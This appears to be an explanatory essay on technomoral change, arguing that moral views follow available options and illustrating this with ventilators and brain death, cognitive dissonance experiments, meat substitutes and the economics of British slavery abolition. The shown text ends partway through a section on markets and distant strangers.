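# How Moral Views Follow the Options People Have, and What That Means for AI

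## The claim that moral views follow available options

Technomoral change is a change in a community's moral beliefs and practices that a technology helps cause. Typically, an invention gives people a new way to act, or makes an old way cheaper or safer, and some years later they or their children judge some kind of conduct differently. Scholars have looked for this pattern in the history of contraception, the plough and slavery, and some now look for it in artificial intelligence (AI). AI is unusual because its developers try to make it follow human values while it changes what many people can do. If what people can do shapes what they value, AI may change the values it is meant to follow.

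An *option set* is the actions open to a person at a given time, along with the burdens and benefits of each. Someone with a well at the door and someone with a well two miles away can both wash every day, but their option sets differ because washing takes the second person more effort. The claim that moral views follow options concerns only *social morality*, which is what a community believes is right and wrong. Philosophers call what actually is right and wrong ideal morality. In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) explicitly limit their account to social morality and take no position on whether moral truth is the same at all times and places. A person who thinks slavery was always wrong can therefore accept any account of why people came to see it as wrong.

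### From "sometimes contributes" to "determines"

The weakest form of the claim is that technology sometimes contributes to moral change, which few people would deny. Hillenbrink and Löhr (2026), for example, argue in *Do New Technologies Change Our Moral Norms?* that the mechanical ventilator, autonomous weapons and gene editing push people to rethink their norms by creating situations that existing ideas of death, responsibility and health no longer fit.

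A bolder claim is that some changes could not come about without a particular technology. In *Politics*, from around 350 BCE, Aristotle says that if the shuttle wove and the plectrum played the lyre with no hand to guide them, "chief workmen would not want servants, nor masters slaves." He adds at once that a shuttle makes things while a slave serves the business of living, so a self-moving loom would not obviously replace a household slave. Aristotle links the masters' need for slaves to the lack of machines, but he defends slavery morally on other grounds, arguing that some people are slaves by nature and that slavery is good for them. He also reports opponents who already held that slavery was contrary to nature and therefore unjust. They lived some two thousand years before the first spinning machines, which counts against the idea that nobody can condemn a practice until a machine has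 replaced it.

In *The German Ideology* (1845–46), Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels wrote that "slavery cannot be abolished without the steam-engine and the mule and spinning ..." (the mule and the jenny were machines for spinning thread). This claim is about what it takes to end slavery, not what people thought of it. They argued that people cannot be free while they lack enough food, drink, housing and clothing, so liberation requires industry and better farming. Elsewhere in the text, they trace ethics, religion and philosophy to material production. Even there, they allow for influence in both directions, since "circumstances make men just as much as men make circumstances."

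In *Anti-Dühring* (1877), Engels called all moral theories up to his own time the product, "in the last analysis", of a society's economic conditions. He gave the example of a society where nobody had any motive left to steal, and said people there would laugh at a preacher who solemnly told them not to. The example supports less than Engels wanted, because a society can stop needing a rule against theft without coming to think theft is right.

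The most extreme version of this claim is technological determinism, which Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, define as the view that a society's technology determines its culture and norms, or its members' beliefs and behaviour. They reject it, as do most scholars of technomoral change. They argue that a technology may drive a moral change, enable it, trigger it or carry it past a tipping point, but is never the only cause. Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, quotes the motto of the 1933 Chicago World's Fair, "Science Finds – Industry Applies – Man Conforms", as an example of the view he opposes. He objects that people's demands for safety and sustainability shape machines too. He also discusses a capsule of artificial blood that lets a bride who has had sex pass as a virgin. The capsule helps her escape the rule that brides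 must be virgins, but it also helps keep the rule in place, because she still appears to obey it. Nobody could predict from the device alone which effect will be stronger. Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, finds no "prime mover", whether technology or class struggle, behind every change in values. He recommends that researchers explain particular changes in particular places instead of seeking a general law.

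Almost nothing could refute the claim that technology sometimes contributes to moral change. It is more useful to test whether a particular moral change came when it did, or spread as far as it did, because people's options had changed, and whether it would otherwise have been slower or smaller.

### Six mechanisms

Danaher and Sætra list six ways in which technology can change social morality. Two work through decisions, three through relationships and one through perception.

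1. Technology adds options, and sometimes removes them. Ventilators let doctors keep a body working after the brain has died.
2. It changes what a choice costs. Contraception made sex outside marriage less risky.
3. It makes new relationships possible, with distant people and perhaps with machines.
4. It changes what people in a relationship expect of one another. Colleagues with email expect prompt replies.
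5. It shifts the balance of power. Car buyers who could compare prices online met more honest salespeople.
6. It changes how people see things, through new information, images and metaphors. Ultrasound shows the foetus as a possible patient.

Danaher and Sætra offer the list as a classification. They do not claim that it is complete or that one mechanism outweighs another, and they do not measure how often or how strongly each one works. The six mechanisms also overlap. Danaher and Sætra treat changed expectations within a relationship as a special case of new options and changed costs, and they point out that an option has no effect until people notice it.

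New options matter morally because they raise questions nobody had to answer before. Once doctors could keep a body alive after the brain had stopped, they could also preserve organs that would otherwise have been lost, and someone had to decide whether doing so was acceptable. Most ethicists concluded that it was, preferably with the patient's prior consent.

A new option can also remove an old excuse. Someone with two friends celebrating on the same evening in distant towns once had to disappoint one of them, and could say so without shame. With a car, that person can see both, and may have promised to. When telephones had wires, anyone who left the house was out of reach, and nobody had to account for it. Someone with a mobile phone who can't be reached has usually chosen not to be, and friends and employers can ask why. As Swierstra explains, philosophers commonly hold that "ought implies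 can", so a bystander who cannot swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning man. He adds that "can sometimes implies ought", because a duty may arise if the bystander learns to swim or a boat turns up.

Some devices take options away, usually by giving a new option to someone else or to the same person at an earlier time. An alcohol interlock stops a car from starting when the driver has been drinking. A driver who chooses to fit one gives up the later option of driving home drunk. When a court orders the lock, the court has the new option. In *Capital Volume One*, Marx emphasized the question of whose options an invention enlarges. He quoted Aristotle on shuttles that weave by themselves, and replied that machinery owned by capitalists had lengthened the working day. By his arithmetic, a machine run for 16 hours a day yields as much in seven and a half years as one run for 8 hours a day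 yields in fifteen. Owners therefore had a reason to keep workers on the job longer, because they could recover the machine's price before a better one made it obsolete.

When the option of taking part in a practice spreads to new people, those who already had it may value the practice less. Hopster and colleagues suggest that this happened with duelling in Britain. Fighting with swords took training that few outside the aristocracy had, whereas a tradesman could fire a pistol. Once tradesmen duelled, a duel no longer marked out a gentleman, and aristocrats had less reason to defend the custom. Hopster and colleagues present the pistol's role as their own conjecture, added to an existing account of the duel's decline.

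The second mechanism is a change in costs. For Danaher and Sætra, the cost of an action includes the effort it takes, its price, and its effect on a person's other values or integrity. Many moral rules work by making it costly to break them, so a technology that changes this cost also changes how strongly the rule constrains people. Anonymous online comments have made it easier to be rude, because the writer doesn't have to face the person they insult. Phone cameras may raise the cost of breaking rules in a strict religious community, where a girl who could once break a rule among friends now risks being recorded.

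When something people value becomes harder to obtain, the moral effect is hard to predict. Danaher and Sætra give the example of truth, which convincing fakes and the volume of online material have made harder to find. People might settle for something easier to obtain, such as reassurance or the company of those who agree with them. Or they might value truth more and admire those who take trouble over it. People can also learn of an option's harms long after its benefits. Travellers knew at once how convenient long flights were but learned only later how the flights affected the climate, and some people now have moral doubts about frequent flying as a result. Views of nuclear power may be becoming more favourable as people weigh its risks against those of climate change.

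### Verdicts, norms and values

In all these cases, people end up judging some conduct differently, but the differences are of more than one kind. The example of an imaginary village helps to distinguish them.

The village forbids indoor fires at night because its roofs are thatch. A fire left burning has a 1 in 50 chance of spreading, and if it spreads the street burns. Say that a night's fire is worth 1 to the household and that a burnt street costs 1,000. The expected cost of a fire is the chance of the disaster multiplied by its size:

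- under thatch, 1/50 × 1,000 = 20
- under tiles, 1/5,000 × 1,000 = 0.2

When the roofs are thatched, a night fire gives the household a gain of 1 and exposes the street to an expected loss of 20, so the villagers rightly think it reckless. Tiled roofs then cut the chance of a spreading fire to 1 in 5,000. The expected loss is now smaller than the household's gain, as it is whenever the chance is below 1 in 1,000, and the villagers judge the fire harmless. They care about warmth and their neighbours' houses exactly as much as before. This is an example of *verdict change*, in which people judge an act differently because its effects or alternatives have changed, while what they care about stays the same.

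*Norm change* occurs when a community drops, adds or alters a rule about a kind of act, and changes what it teaches and punishes. In the village, the council repeals the ban, the watchman stops collecting fines, and parents no longer tell their children that only a careless family keeps a fire after dark. This may happen years after the verdict has changed, or never, and a fine can still be in force after everyone who saw the point of it has died. The village may also add a rule that nobody needed when roofs were thatched, such as one requiring each household to keep its tiles in repair.

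*Value change* is a change in what people care about for its own sake. Suppose that after a few winters with fires, the villagers come to care about long evenings together for their own sake, and a night's fire is now worth 25 to them. They would want fires even under thatch, since 25 is more than 20. But a higher figure does not prove value change, because a run of hard winters could also raise a fire's worth to 25 by making the heat more useful. In that case, only the villagers' verdict would have changed.

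According to Swierstra, a value gives the "why" of a norm, and a norm gives the "how" of a value. For example, people value trust, and the norm that they should keep their promises is one way to secure it. Others use the words differently. Van de Poel includes changed norms about the dying among his examples of "value change", while many psychologists follow Shalom Schwartz, who held that all people share ten basic values and that only their relative importance can change. People may therefore disagree about whether a technology changed people's values because they define "value" differently.

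A traveller who visited the village before and after the tiles arrived would see dark windows and then lit ones, but could not tell from this whether verdicts, norms or values had changed. People may also follow a norm they privately reject because they believe that others approve of it. Van de Poel takes this point from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who calls it pluralistic ignorance. Her example is female genital cutting, which in several countries is much more common than support for it. A researcher who inferred beliefs from behaviour would overestimate support in those countries and underestimate it in Yemen, where support is 41% and prevalence is 22.6%.

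A reversal would help to tell the changes apart. If the kiln failed and the village went back to thatch, people who had changed only their verdict would put out their fires, while people who had come to value the evenings might not. Such clear reversals are rare in history, so historians mostly have to infer which change took place from what people wrote, taught and punished.

### From options to institutions

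Van de Poel insists that if technology shapes social morality, it must do so through people, because institutions and machines influence conduct but only individuals act. In the explanation he sketches, a technology changes what individuals gain or lose by a choice. They then behave differently, and their separate choices add up to a shift in the prevailing morality that none of them may have intended. Adding a step to explain why the shift lasts gives this sequence: options change, behaviour changes, judgement changes, and institutions make the result last.

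The ventilator is an example of moral views following the available options. It let doctors sustain a body without a working brain, and they used it to do so. The practice raised doubts about what counted as death, and in 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed a definition based on the loss of brain function. Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025), in *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, stress how much depended on the new concept of "brain death". The ventilator alone had not settled whether doctors could rightly disconnect such patients or take their organs. The concept gave them a moral justification for doing both, and medical codes came to rely on it.

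Any of these links may fail. People can change what they do without changing what they think is right, and Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink ask whether changed behaviour alone is a moral change. On a loose view, a habit of answering messages quickly already counts as one, but on a stricter view, which they find plausible, it counts only once people apply a moral concept to it and speak of a duty to reply. People's judgement may also change before their behaviour, when they already dislike a practice and lack only a *feasible alternative*, meaning another way of meeting the need it serves that is available now and not much worse for those who would have to switch. Institutions can also keep a norm in place long after the conditions that favoured it have gone. Hopster and colleagues call the result a moral niche, an environment in which some norms persist more easily than others. They find one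 in societies that once farmed with the plough, where that history still affects views about women's work.

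## How a change in what people do becomes a change in what they think right

Scholars have described at least four ways in which new behaviour can lead to new moral beliefs. People may lose the excuse that they had no choice. They may adjust their beliefs to fit their acts. Parents and institutions may stop teaching a rule that is no longer useful. And people may form a concept that lets them judge something they had no settled view about. Eating meat is a good test case because many people who eat it dislike harming animals and companies now sell substitutes.

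### The excuse of necessity

Some people continue a practice they dislike because they have no feasible alternative. They see it as a regrettable necessity and don't blame themselves or one another. When an alternative arrives, they lose that excuse, and their dislike can turn into condemnation.

Suppose a woman who eats meat gives the animals' suffering a weight of 3, and gives a weight of 10 to the health, pleasure and convenience she thinks she would lose by giving up meat. She goes on eating it. If a good substitute cuts that loss to 2, her concern for the animals outweighs it, and she starts to think that eating meat is wrong. Her verdict has changed, although her concern is still 3. Her neighbour gives the suffering no weight and has nothing to excuse, so even a free and perfect substitute would not change his opinion. The philosopher Nigel Pleasants explains the spread of opposition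 to slavery in a similar way.

People can keep making the excuse that they have no good alternative after it has stopped being true. Those who would have to pay for a switch have a motive to insist that the alternative is not good enough. They may be right about their own case, since a substitute that suits a well-paid office worker may be no use to a herder.

A practice can also end without many people newly condemning it. Hopster and colleagues point out that plenty of people made moral arguments against duelling while it was common, but gentlemen kept fighting. When the custom died out in Britain, practice came to match what those critics already believed. Some former supporters probably changed their minds too, but historians can't tell how many just from the fact that the custom ended.

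Sometimes an alternative arrives after people have stopped feeling uneasy about what they do. In *An Axiomatic Model of Cognitive Dissonance*, Yang imagines a man who takes a job at a chemical plant during a slump. He thinks the chemical he handles is equally likely to be safe or poisonous. The job is worth 2 to him if it is safe and −4 if it is poisonous, so he expects −1. He takes it because staying out of the plant would bring him −4. When the economy recovers, leaving would bring him 0, and he would leave if he still believed what he did at the start. But he has been handling the chemical every day, and to quiet his fear he has persuaded himself that it is probably safe. If p is the chance he now gives to poison, he expects 2(1 − p) − 4p = 2 − 6p from staying, so he prefers to stay whenever p is below 1/3. His case resembles what philosophers call an adaptive preference, where people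 stop wanting what they cannot have.

### Adjusting beliefs to fit acts

The worker's change of mind is an example of *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when what they do clashes with what they believe. They can ease it by changing the belief. The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed the theory in 1957. In a 1960 experiment, Keith Davis and Edward Jones had students tell a fellow student that he or she was shallow and untrustworthy. Those who had delivered the insult were more likely than others to lower their opinion of the victim. In 1964, David Glass found the same effect in people who gave another participant electric shocks despite objecting to the use of shocks in research.

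Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2015), in *Explaining Attitudes from Behavior*, cite both experiments in support of a formal model. In the model, people's preferences affect how they act, as political scientists usually assume, but their actions also affect their preferences. Two people with the same interests and information may therefore disagree because they have acted differently in the past.

A simplified version of their model uses one equation. Let x be a person's attitude to some practice, where 0 means full opposition and 1 full support, and let a be what the person does, on the same scale. Holding an attitude far from one's acts is uncomfortable, but so is changing one's mind. The person settles on the new attitude x′ that makes the total discomfort as small as possible:

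k(a − x′)² + (x′ − x)²

The first term is the clash between act and attitude, the second is the change of mind, and k is the weight of the first relative to the second. The minimum is at

x′ = (x + ka)/(1 + k)

Suppose someone with k = 0.25 opposes the practice completely (x = 0) but takes part in it fully (a = 1). After one round, their attitude is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. If they keep taking part fully, it rises to 0.36 after the second round, passes 0.5 on the fourth and reaches about 0.89 on the tenth.

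This differs from Acharya and colleagues' basic model in two ways. In their model, the discomfort of a clash is proportional to the gap, not to its square. The person then moves towards the act by a fixed step, κ, or closes the gap if it is smaller than κ. With a step of 0.2, the attitude goes to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and reaches 1 on the fifth round. The weighted average above comes from the paper's model of empathy, where a person adjusts to another person's position rather than to an act of their own.

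The second difference, which matters more, is that people in the empathy model stay tied to the attitude they started with, however long they keep adjusting. Two people who start at 0 and 1, each with k = 0.25, end up at 1/6 and 5/6 and stay there. If the person in the example above were tied to a starting attitude of 0, ten rounds would leave the attitude at 0.2, the same as one round. So a habit wears away an objection only if people adjust from their most recent attitude each time rather than their original one.

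Acharya and colleagues leave open why people first act against their attitudes. One possible reason is that a new technology can make an act cheap or convenient before people have decided whether they approve of it. People can also ease the resulting discomfort by stopping, telling themselves the act is trivial, or denying that they were responsible, and then their moral belief may not change.

### Doubts about the experiments

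Much of the evidence for dissonance comes from two kinds of experiment, and both have run into trouble.

In the free-choice experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rank a set of items, choose between two of them, and then rank the set again. The chosen item usually rises in the ranking and the rejected one falls. Psychologists took this "spreading" to show that choosing something makes people like it more. In *Rationalization and Cognitive Dissonance*, Chen (2008) objected that these studies assumed researchers could measure preferences perfectly.

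Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, explain the problem with two imaginary participants, Jane and John, who each choose between the items they ranked seventh and ninth. Jane picks her seventh, while John picks his ninth, which suggests his first ranking was careless and he may have liked the ninth item better all along. When he ranks the items again, he is likely to put it higher, whether or not choosing affected him. The researcher then counts the move as a change of preference.

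A control group that ranked the items twice without choosing did not solve this. Researchers dropped participants who chose the item they had ranked lower, about a quarter on average. They could not drop the same sort of people from the control group, because nobody there had made a choice. In their own experiments, Chen and Risen found spreading even when participants made both rankings before they chose, so choosing could not have caused it.

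Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that the theorem behind this criticism is incorrect as stated, though they recovered part of it. They also pointed out that spreading appears in some designs without the alleged flaw, such as those where people choose blindly. The practical criticism was still sound enough that researchers redesigned their experiments. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of d = 0.40. (Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation; psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.) They found no sign that selective publication explained the result, so some of the effect seems to be real.

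Whether choosing something makes people like it more may depend on what they are choosing between. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) reports a large online experiment with lotteries that paid real money. Each participant first chose between a target lottery and another that was obviously better or obviously worse, which let the experimenters decide at random who would pick the target. Participants then chose between the target and a third lottery. Those who had picked the target earlier chose it about as often as those who had rejected it. This counts against the idea that choosing something is enough to make people like it more. But the first choice involved no trade-off, and dissonance theory predicts discomfort when people give up something good or accept something bad, so the experiment is a weak test of that theory.

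In the other kind of experiment, which is closer to moral life, researchers get people to argue for a position they oppose and then check whether their views have changed. The theory predicts more change when people feel they could have refused, because those who had to comply can blame the experimenter. In 1983 Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper asked students who opposed a ban on alcohol on campus to write in favour of one. They reported a very large effect, d = 2.40, with ten students per group.

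Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the experiment with improvements in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 students and used 3,822 of them in the main comparisons. In nearly every laboratory, the unwelcome proposal was a rise in tuition fees. One group wrote arguments for it after the experimenter reminded them that they were free to decline. A second group was simply told to write the same kind of arguments. A third group, also free to decline, suggested other policies for the university to look into. Afterwards, all three groups rated their support for higher fees from 1 to 9.

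| Group | Average support for the proposal |
|---|---|
| Argued for it, reminded they could decline | 2.60 |
| Argued for it, on instruction | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other policies | 2.14 |

The reminder made no difference to attitudes (d = −0.03), although students who heard it felt freer to refuse. Arguing for the proposal made a small difference (d = 0.26).

It is unclear whether dissonance produced even this small difference. The students may have persuaded themselves by thinking up reasons, which would not require any discomfort. Those who argued for higher fees did report more discomfort and conflict than those who wrote about other policies, which fits Festinger's theory. But among students who had agreed freely, those who felt the most discomfort supported the rise least, and Vaidis and colleagues found no evidence that discomfort caused the change.

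Some critics think the test was unfair because students in the instructed group may also have felt free enough to experience dissonance. On average, they rated their freedom to decline at 4.44 on a scale from 1 to 9, close to the midpoint. In *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, Pauer and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, among students who argued for the proposal, attitudes moved further in those who reported feeling freer. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) reply in *When Replication Fails* that this is only a correlation. A student who strongly objects to higher fees may both feel less free while defending them and be harder to persuade. They add that nine earlier studies reported support for the theory even though their instructed groups felt freer than this one. None of the earlier studies they list had more than 70 people per condition, and many had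 about ten.

Sleegers and colleagues say that they tested one procedure and did not refute the theory. There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory. Acharya and colleagues cite a study by Sendhil Mullainathan and Ebonya Washington, who compared Americans just old enough to vote in an election with those just too young. Those who had been old enough were more polarised later. Which side of the age cutoff a person fell on was close to chance, so the difference is hard to explain by the kind of person who votes.

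Acting against a belief probably weakens it a little on average, though psychologists still dispute why. If being free to refuse makes no difference, laws and employers might shift people's beliefs about as effectively as markets do. But students' views on fees minutes after a five-minute task are very different from a community's moral beliefs over decades. The model's jump from 0.2 to 0.89 depends on the effect building up with repetition, which an experiment with one essay cannot test.

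### Teaching what pays

A society's moral beliefs can also change without anyone changing their mind, because each generation has to learn them anew. *Socialisation* is the effort that parents, schools, churches and states put into passing on norms. When a technology makes a norm less useful, they may put less effort into teaching it, and children may grow up holding it less firmly.

The economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier built the standard model of this process around 2000. Suppose that everyone holds one of two traits, a or b. Say that a is the belief that eating meat is wrong and b is the belief that it is fine. Parents try to pass on their own trait. If they fail, the child copies an adult picked at random from the whole population. The share of people who hold a then changes as follows:

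dq/dt = q(1 − q)(d_a − d_b)

- q is the share of the population that holds a, so 1 − q is the share that holds b.
- t is time, measured in generations, and dq/dt is how fast q is changing.
- d_a is the chance that parents who hold a succeed in passing it on directly.
- d_b is the same chance for parents who hold b.

If the two kinds of parent are equally successful, the shares don't change. Suppose 10% of people hold a, and d_a is 0.5 while d_b is 0.3. Then q rises by about 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018 in a generation, or just under two percentage points. If the population were evenly split, q would rise by five points with the same difference in success. So a belief that few people hold spreads slowly at first, even when its holders are much better teachers.

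People's options affect d_a and d_b, the chances that parents succeed in passing on their own trait, because parents try harder when more seems to depend on the lesson. Economists have used a related model to explain why parents instilled less sexual shame as contraception improved. But Bisin and Verdier assume that parents judge their children's lives by the parents' own tastes, so parents may go on teaching a rule long after it has stopped doing the child any good. Parents in a minority also have a reason to try harder than others, since their child is unlikely to pick up the trait from strangers. As a result, both beliefs can survive indefinitely, and a change in payoffs may only change the share of people who hold each one.

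Acharya and colleagues combine teaching with dissonance in a model of ethnic hatred. To decide whether to attack a weaker group, each member of a dominant group copies whichever of his parents' neighbours did best materially. He also inherits a parent's hostility, measured from 0 to 1, then raises it by a small step if he is violent or lowers it by the same step if he is not. With a step of 0.1, six violent generations take a family from 0 to 0.6. If violence then no longer brings a material advantage and the family gives it up, the hostility takes six peaceful generations to disappear. Average hostility across the society can even keep rising for a time after violence begins to decline.

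Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that German regions with pogroms against Jews at the time of the Black Death had more intense antisemitism in the 1920s, more than 500 years later, and gave more support to the Nazi party. The comparison shows that something lasted in those places, but it cannot show that parents handed it down. Other local differences may have lasted as well. If parents did hand it down, a society's morals may reflect the options its members' great-grandparents had.

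### New concepts

Sometimes people have no moral belief to adjust or teach because they don't know how to classify the case in front of them. Halsband (2025), in *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance*, describes the confusion over the ventilated patients who prompted the concept of "brain death". These patients were dead judged by brain activity and independent breathing, but alive judged by the heart. Relatives and clinicians did not know how to treat them, since people have different duties to a patient than to a corpse. The new concept put these patients in a category that already had rules.

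In their reply to Danaher and Sætra, Hopster and colleagues call this conceptual mediation. They regard it as a second step, in which the available concepts shape the moral effect of the mechanisms Danaher and Sætra list. Their other example is "reproductive autonomy", whose moral implications became definite as new medical technologies appeared. It is hard to tell how much difference the concept makes on its own. Doctors who needed a rule for ventilated patients might have reached a similar one under another name, or kept the old definition of death and argued about when they could let a living patient die.

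A concept made to fit one machine may fit the next one badly. When organs come from a donor whose heart has stopped, doctors wait until circulation and breathing have ceased irreversibly and declare death before surgeons remove the organs. In a newer technique, normothermic regional perfusion, after declaring death they use equipment outside the body to restore circulation to some regions, which keeps the organs in better condition. In one version they clamp the vessels that lead to the brain. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Life of Organs in an Age of Technological Innovation* (2026) reports that the wide use of this technique has renewed old debates about how to determine death. If the donor was dead because circulation had stopped for good, restarting it seems to undermine the declaration. Someone could reply that the donor is still dead because no blood reaches the brain, but the doctors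 relied on a different reason when they declared death.

### Meat as a live test

People enjoy meat but disapprove of hurting animals, a conflict psychologists call the "meat paradox". In 2010 Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian tested one way people might resolve this conflict. They gave some participants dried beef and others dried nuts, then asked them about animals. Those who had eaten beef felt less obliged to show moral concern for animals in general, and they gave a cow a lower moral status. In 2012 Bastian, Loughnan and two colleagues found that people credited animals they considered edible with less of a mind, and that people who expected to eat meat soon credited food animals with less of a mind than people who did not. Dissonance theory predicts these results. But the studies were small compared with the 39-laboratory replication, and would need to be repeated on that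 scale before anyone could rely on the size of the effect.

If eating meat lowers people's regard for animals, substitutes might raise it again. The clearest test would be to offer good substitutes to a randomly chosen group of households for several months, then compare their views of animals with those of households that received no offer. The timing and pattern of any change would help show its cause. If the offer worked by removing an excuse for eating meat, people who turned it down should also feel moral pressure. If people were adjusting their beliefs to fit their behavior, the change should appear mainly in those who had stopped eating meat, including any who stopped only to save money. If the change came through teaching, it would appear later, in the children.

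Meat substitutes have not yet provided this test on a large scale. Plant-based burgers have been in supermarkets for years, but by 2025 plant-based products had not displaced much meat. In 2020, Singapore became the first country to allow the sale of cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells. The United States followed in 2023, but Florida and Alabama banned sales in 2024, and by 2025 companies were still selling only tiny amounts.

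The predicted moral shift has not clearly appeared. In Gallup's polls, 6% of Americans called themselves vegetarian in 1999 and 4% did in 2023. But these polls measure what people say they eat, and people could come to think worse of eating meat while still doing it. The results are also weak evidence against the claim that moral views follow options, because for many meat-eaters, substitutes are still more expensive or less pleasant than meat, and so are not yet a feasible alternative. Hopster and colleagues include the change in views about eating meat among their cases, as a moral revolution that is arguably still under way. The claim would be in doubt if substitutes matched meat on price and taste, most people switched, and a generation later they gave cows no more moral consideration than their parents had.

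## Slavery, free labour and the timing of abolition

Slavery is older than writing, and for most of its history free people accepted it and hardly anyone tried to abolish it. In 1787 a small committee in London began to campaign against the British slave trade. About a century later, in 1888, Brazil freed its last slaves, and slavery was then illegal throughout the Americas.

A few people had condemned slavery much earlier, including the opponents Aristotle mentions and Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop who preached against owning human beings. Roman and medieval lawyers called slavery contrary to nature but continued to regulate it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown explains that critics before the eighteenth century attacked particular practices, such as Spain's enslavement of Native Americans, and that nobody organised a movement against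 slavery as such. Since the idea that slavery is wrong was not new in 1787, an account of abolition has to explain why it began to influence parliaments then.

### The missing alternative

In a 2010 article, *Moral Argument Is Not Enough*, Pleasants answers that moral criticism had little force until people could see another way of getting the work done. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. For most of history, free people saw slavery as a natural and unavoidable part of social life.
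2. They did not lack information. They could see that slaves suffered, and they dreaded becoming slaves themselves.
3. Nor did they lack some moral capacity that later generations acquired.
4. What they could not do was picture their society running without slaves, and people seldom go on condemning what they think they can't do without.
5. By the late eighteenth century, wage labourers were doing much of the work in Britain and the northern United States, and both were prosperous. Slavery began to look dispensable.
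6. Old moral objections then gained a following, and institutions gave way.

Pleasants (2018), in *Would Aristotle Have Seen the Wrongness of Slavery*, argues that people who denounce racism today have no better moral psychology than the racists who came before them. Many readers will resist this claim because they may think abolitionists simply saw something their ancestors had missed. But Pleasants quotes the historian Thomas Haskell, who held that before the eighteenth century practically nobody, however compassionate, "regarded slavery as an intolerable evil".

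But wage labour was not new either. Building accounts from the Erechtheion, a temple in Athens, list citizens, resident foreigners and slaves doing the same work for the same daily pay. Slavery had largely disappeared from England by about 1200. If seeing free people work for wages were enough to make abolition possible, critics of slavery should have had a chance to succeed centuries earlier.

Pleasants can reply that an alternative makes effective criticism possible but not certain. He could also say that it has to be an alternative for the work in question, which in 1787 meant growing sugar in the Caribbean. Free labour was still unproven there. Adam Smith had argued in 1776 that free workers cost less than slaves in the end, because they have a reason to work well. Planters presumably disagreed, since they went on buying slaves. People in Britain who would never have to run a plantation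 could most easily imagine one using paid workers.

### Whether slavery had stopped paying

The historian Eric Williams gave a more strictly economic explanation in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that profits from slavery had helped finance British industry, which then outgrew its need for slavery. After American independence, the sugar islands lost a cheap source of supplies and faced stronger French competition. British manufacturers wanted cheap sugar and open markets, so they came to resent the duties that protected the planters. On this account, humanitarians persuaded Parliament to ban the slave trade in 1807 and to free the slaves in 1833 because slavery no longer served the most influential people.

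Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977), whose title means economic suicide, that the British slave economy was thriving when Parliament attacked it. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, describe Williams's decline thesis as discredited and give several of the relevant figures. British ships carried 52% of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Both shares were rising. The British West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21% in 1803–07, the period in which Parliament abolished the slave trade. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, also rejects the idea that the trade died naturally as industrial capitalism grew.

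Williams's argument fits 1833 somewhat better, since the islands had lost ground by then, though partly because of the abolition of the slave trade in 1807. In the 35 years after 1807, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in rival slave economies, which could still import workers, more than tripled.

Kaufmann and Pape also estimate what Britain's campaign against slavery cost it between 1808 and 1867:

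| Source of loss | Yearly average, % of national income |
|---|---|
| Lost slave trade, including goods sold to slave traders | 0.55 |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |
| Lost business shipping sugar | 0.23 |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05 |

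They put the total at 1.78%. The eight items add up to 1.95%, and leaving out exports to West Africa would account for the exact difference. Either figure is very large for a moral cause. Norway, the most generous aid donor they considered, gave an average of 1% of its national product. About 5,000 Britons also died, mostly of disease on the West African coast.

Only the last item and the compensation, together 0.14%, were government spending. Most of the rest is business that Kaufmann and Pape think Britain would have done if it had stayed in the slave trade, so the total depends on how long that boom would have lasted. Even a much lower estimate would be a problem for Williams's argument, which requires abolition to have been profitable.

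Later votes in Parliament are also hard for him to explain. The patrols that hunted slave ships took up more than 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet at their peak, and some politicians tried to end them. The economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan studied how members voted on those attempts and found that ideology was the main factor in support for the patrols, according to a summary in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). The patrols freed about 150,000 people but had only a modest effect on the trade. The big fall came after Brazil passed its own law against the trade in 1850, partly under British pressure.

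None of this refutes Pleasants, whose argument requires slavery to have looked dispensable, not unprofitable. But the alternative looked very different to different people. Ending slavery meant more expensive sugar for a family in Manchester, while a planter in Jamaica stood to lose most of what he owned. Parliament overcame the planters' resistance by paying slave owners £20 million, which was about 5% of a year's national income but less than half the assessed value of the slaves. The freed people received no compensation, and the Act made most of them go on working for their old masters as "apprentices", largely without pay, until 1838.

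### Markets and distant strangers

Haskell thought markets contributed to abolition by changing people's habits of mind. In two 1985 essays, he asked when people feel responsible for a stranger's suffering. Everyone knows that people are starving far away. A person could sell their house, fly there and save a few of them, but most people who stay at home don't feel guilty, because a rescue would take such extraordinary measures. If an ordinary act could save them, doing nothing would start to feel like doing harm.

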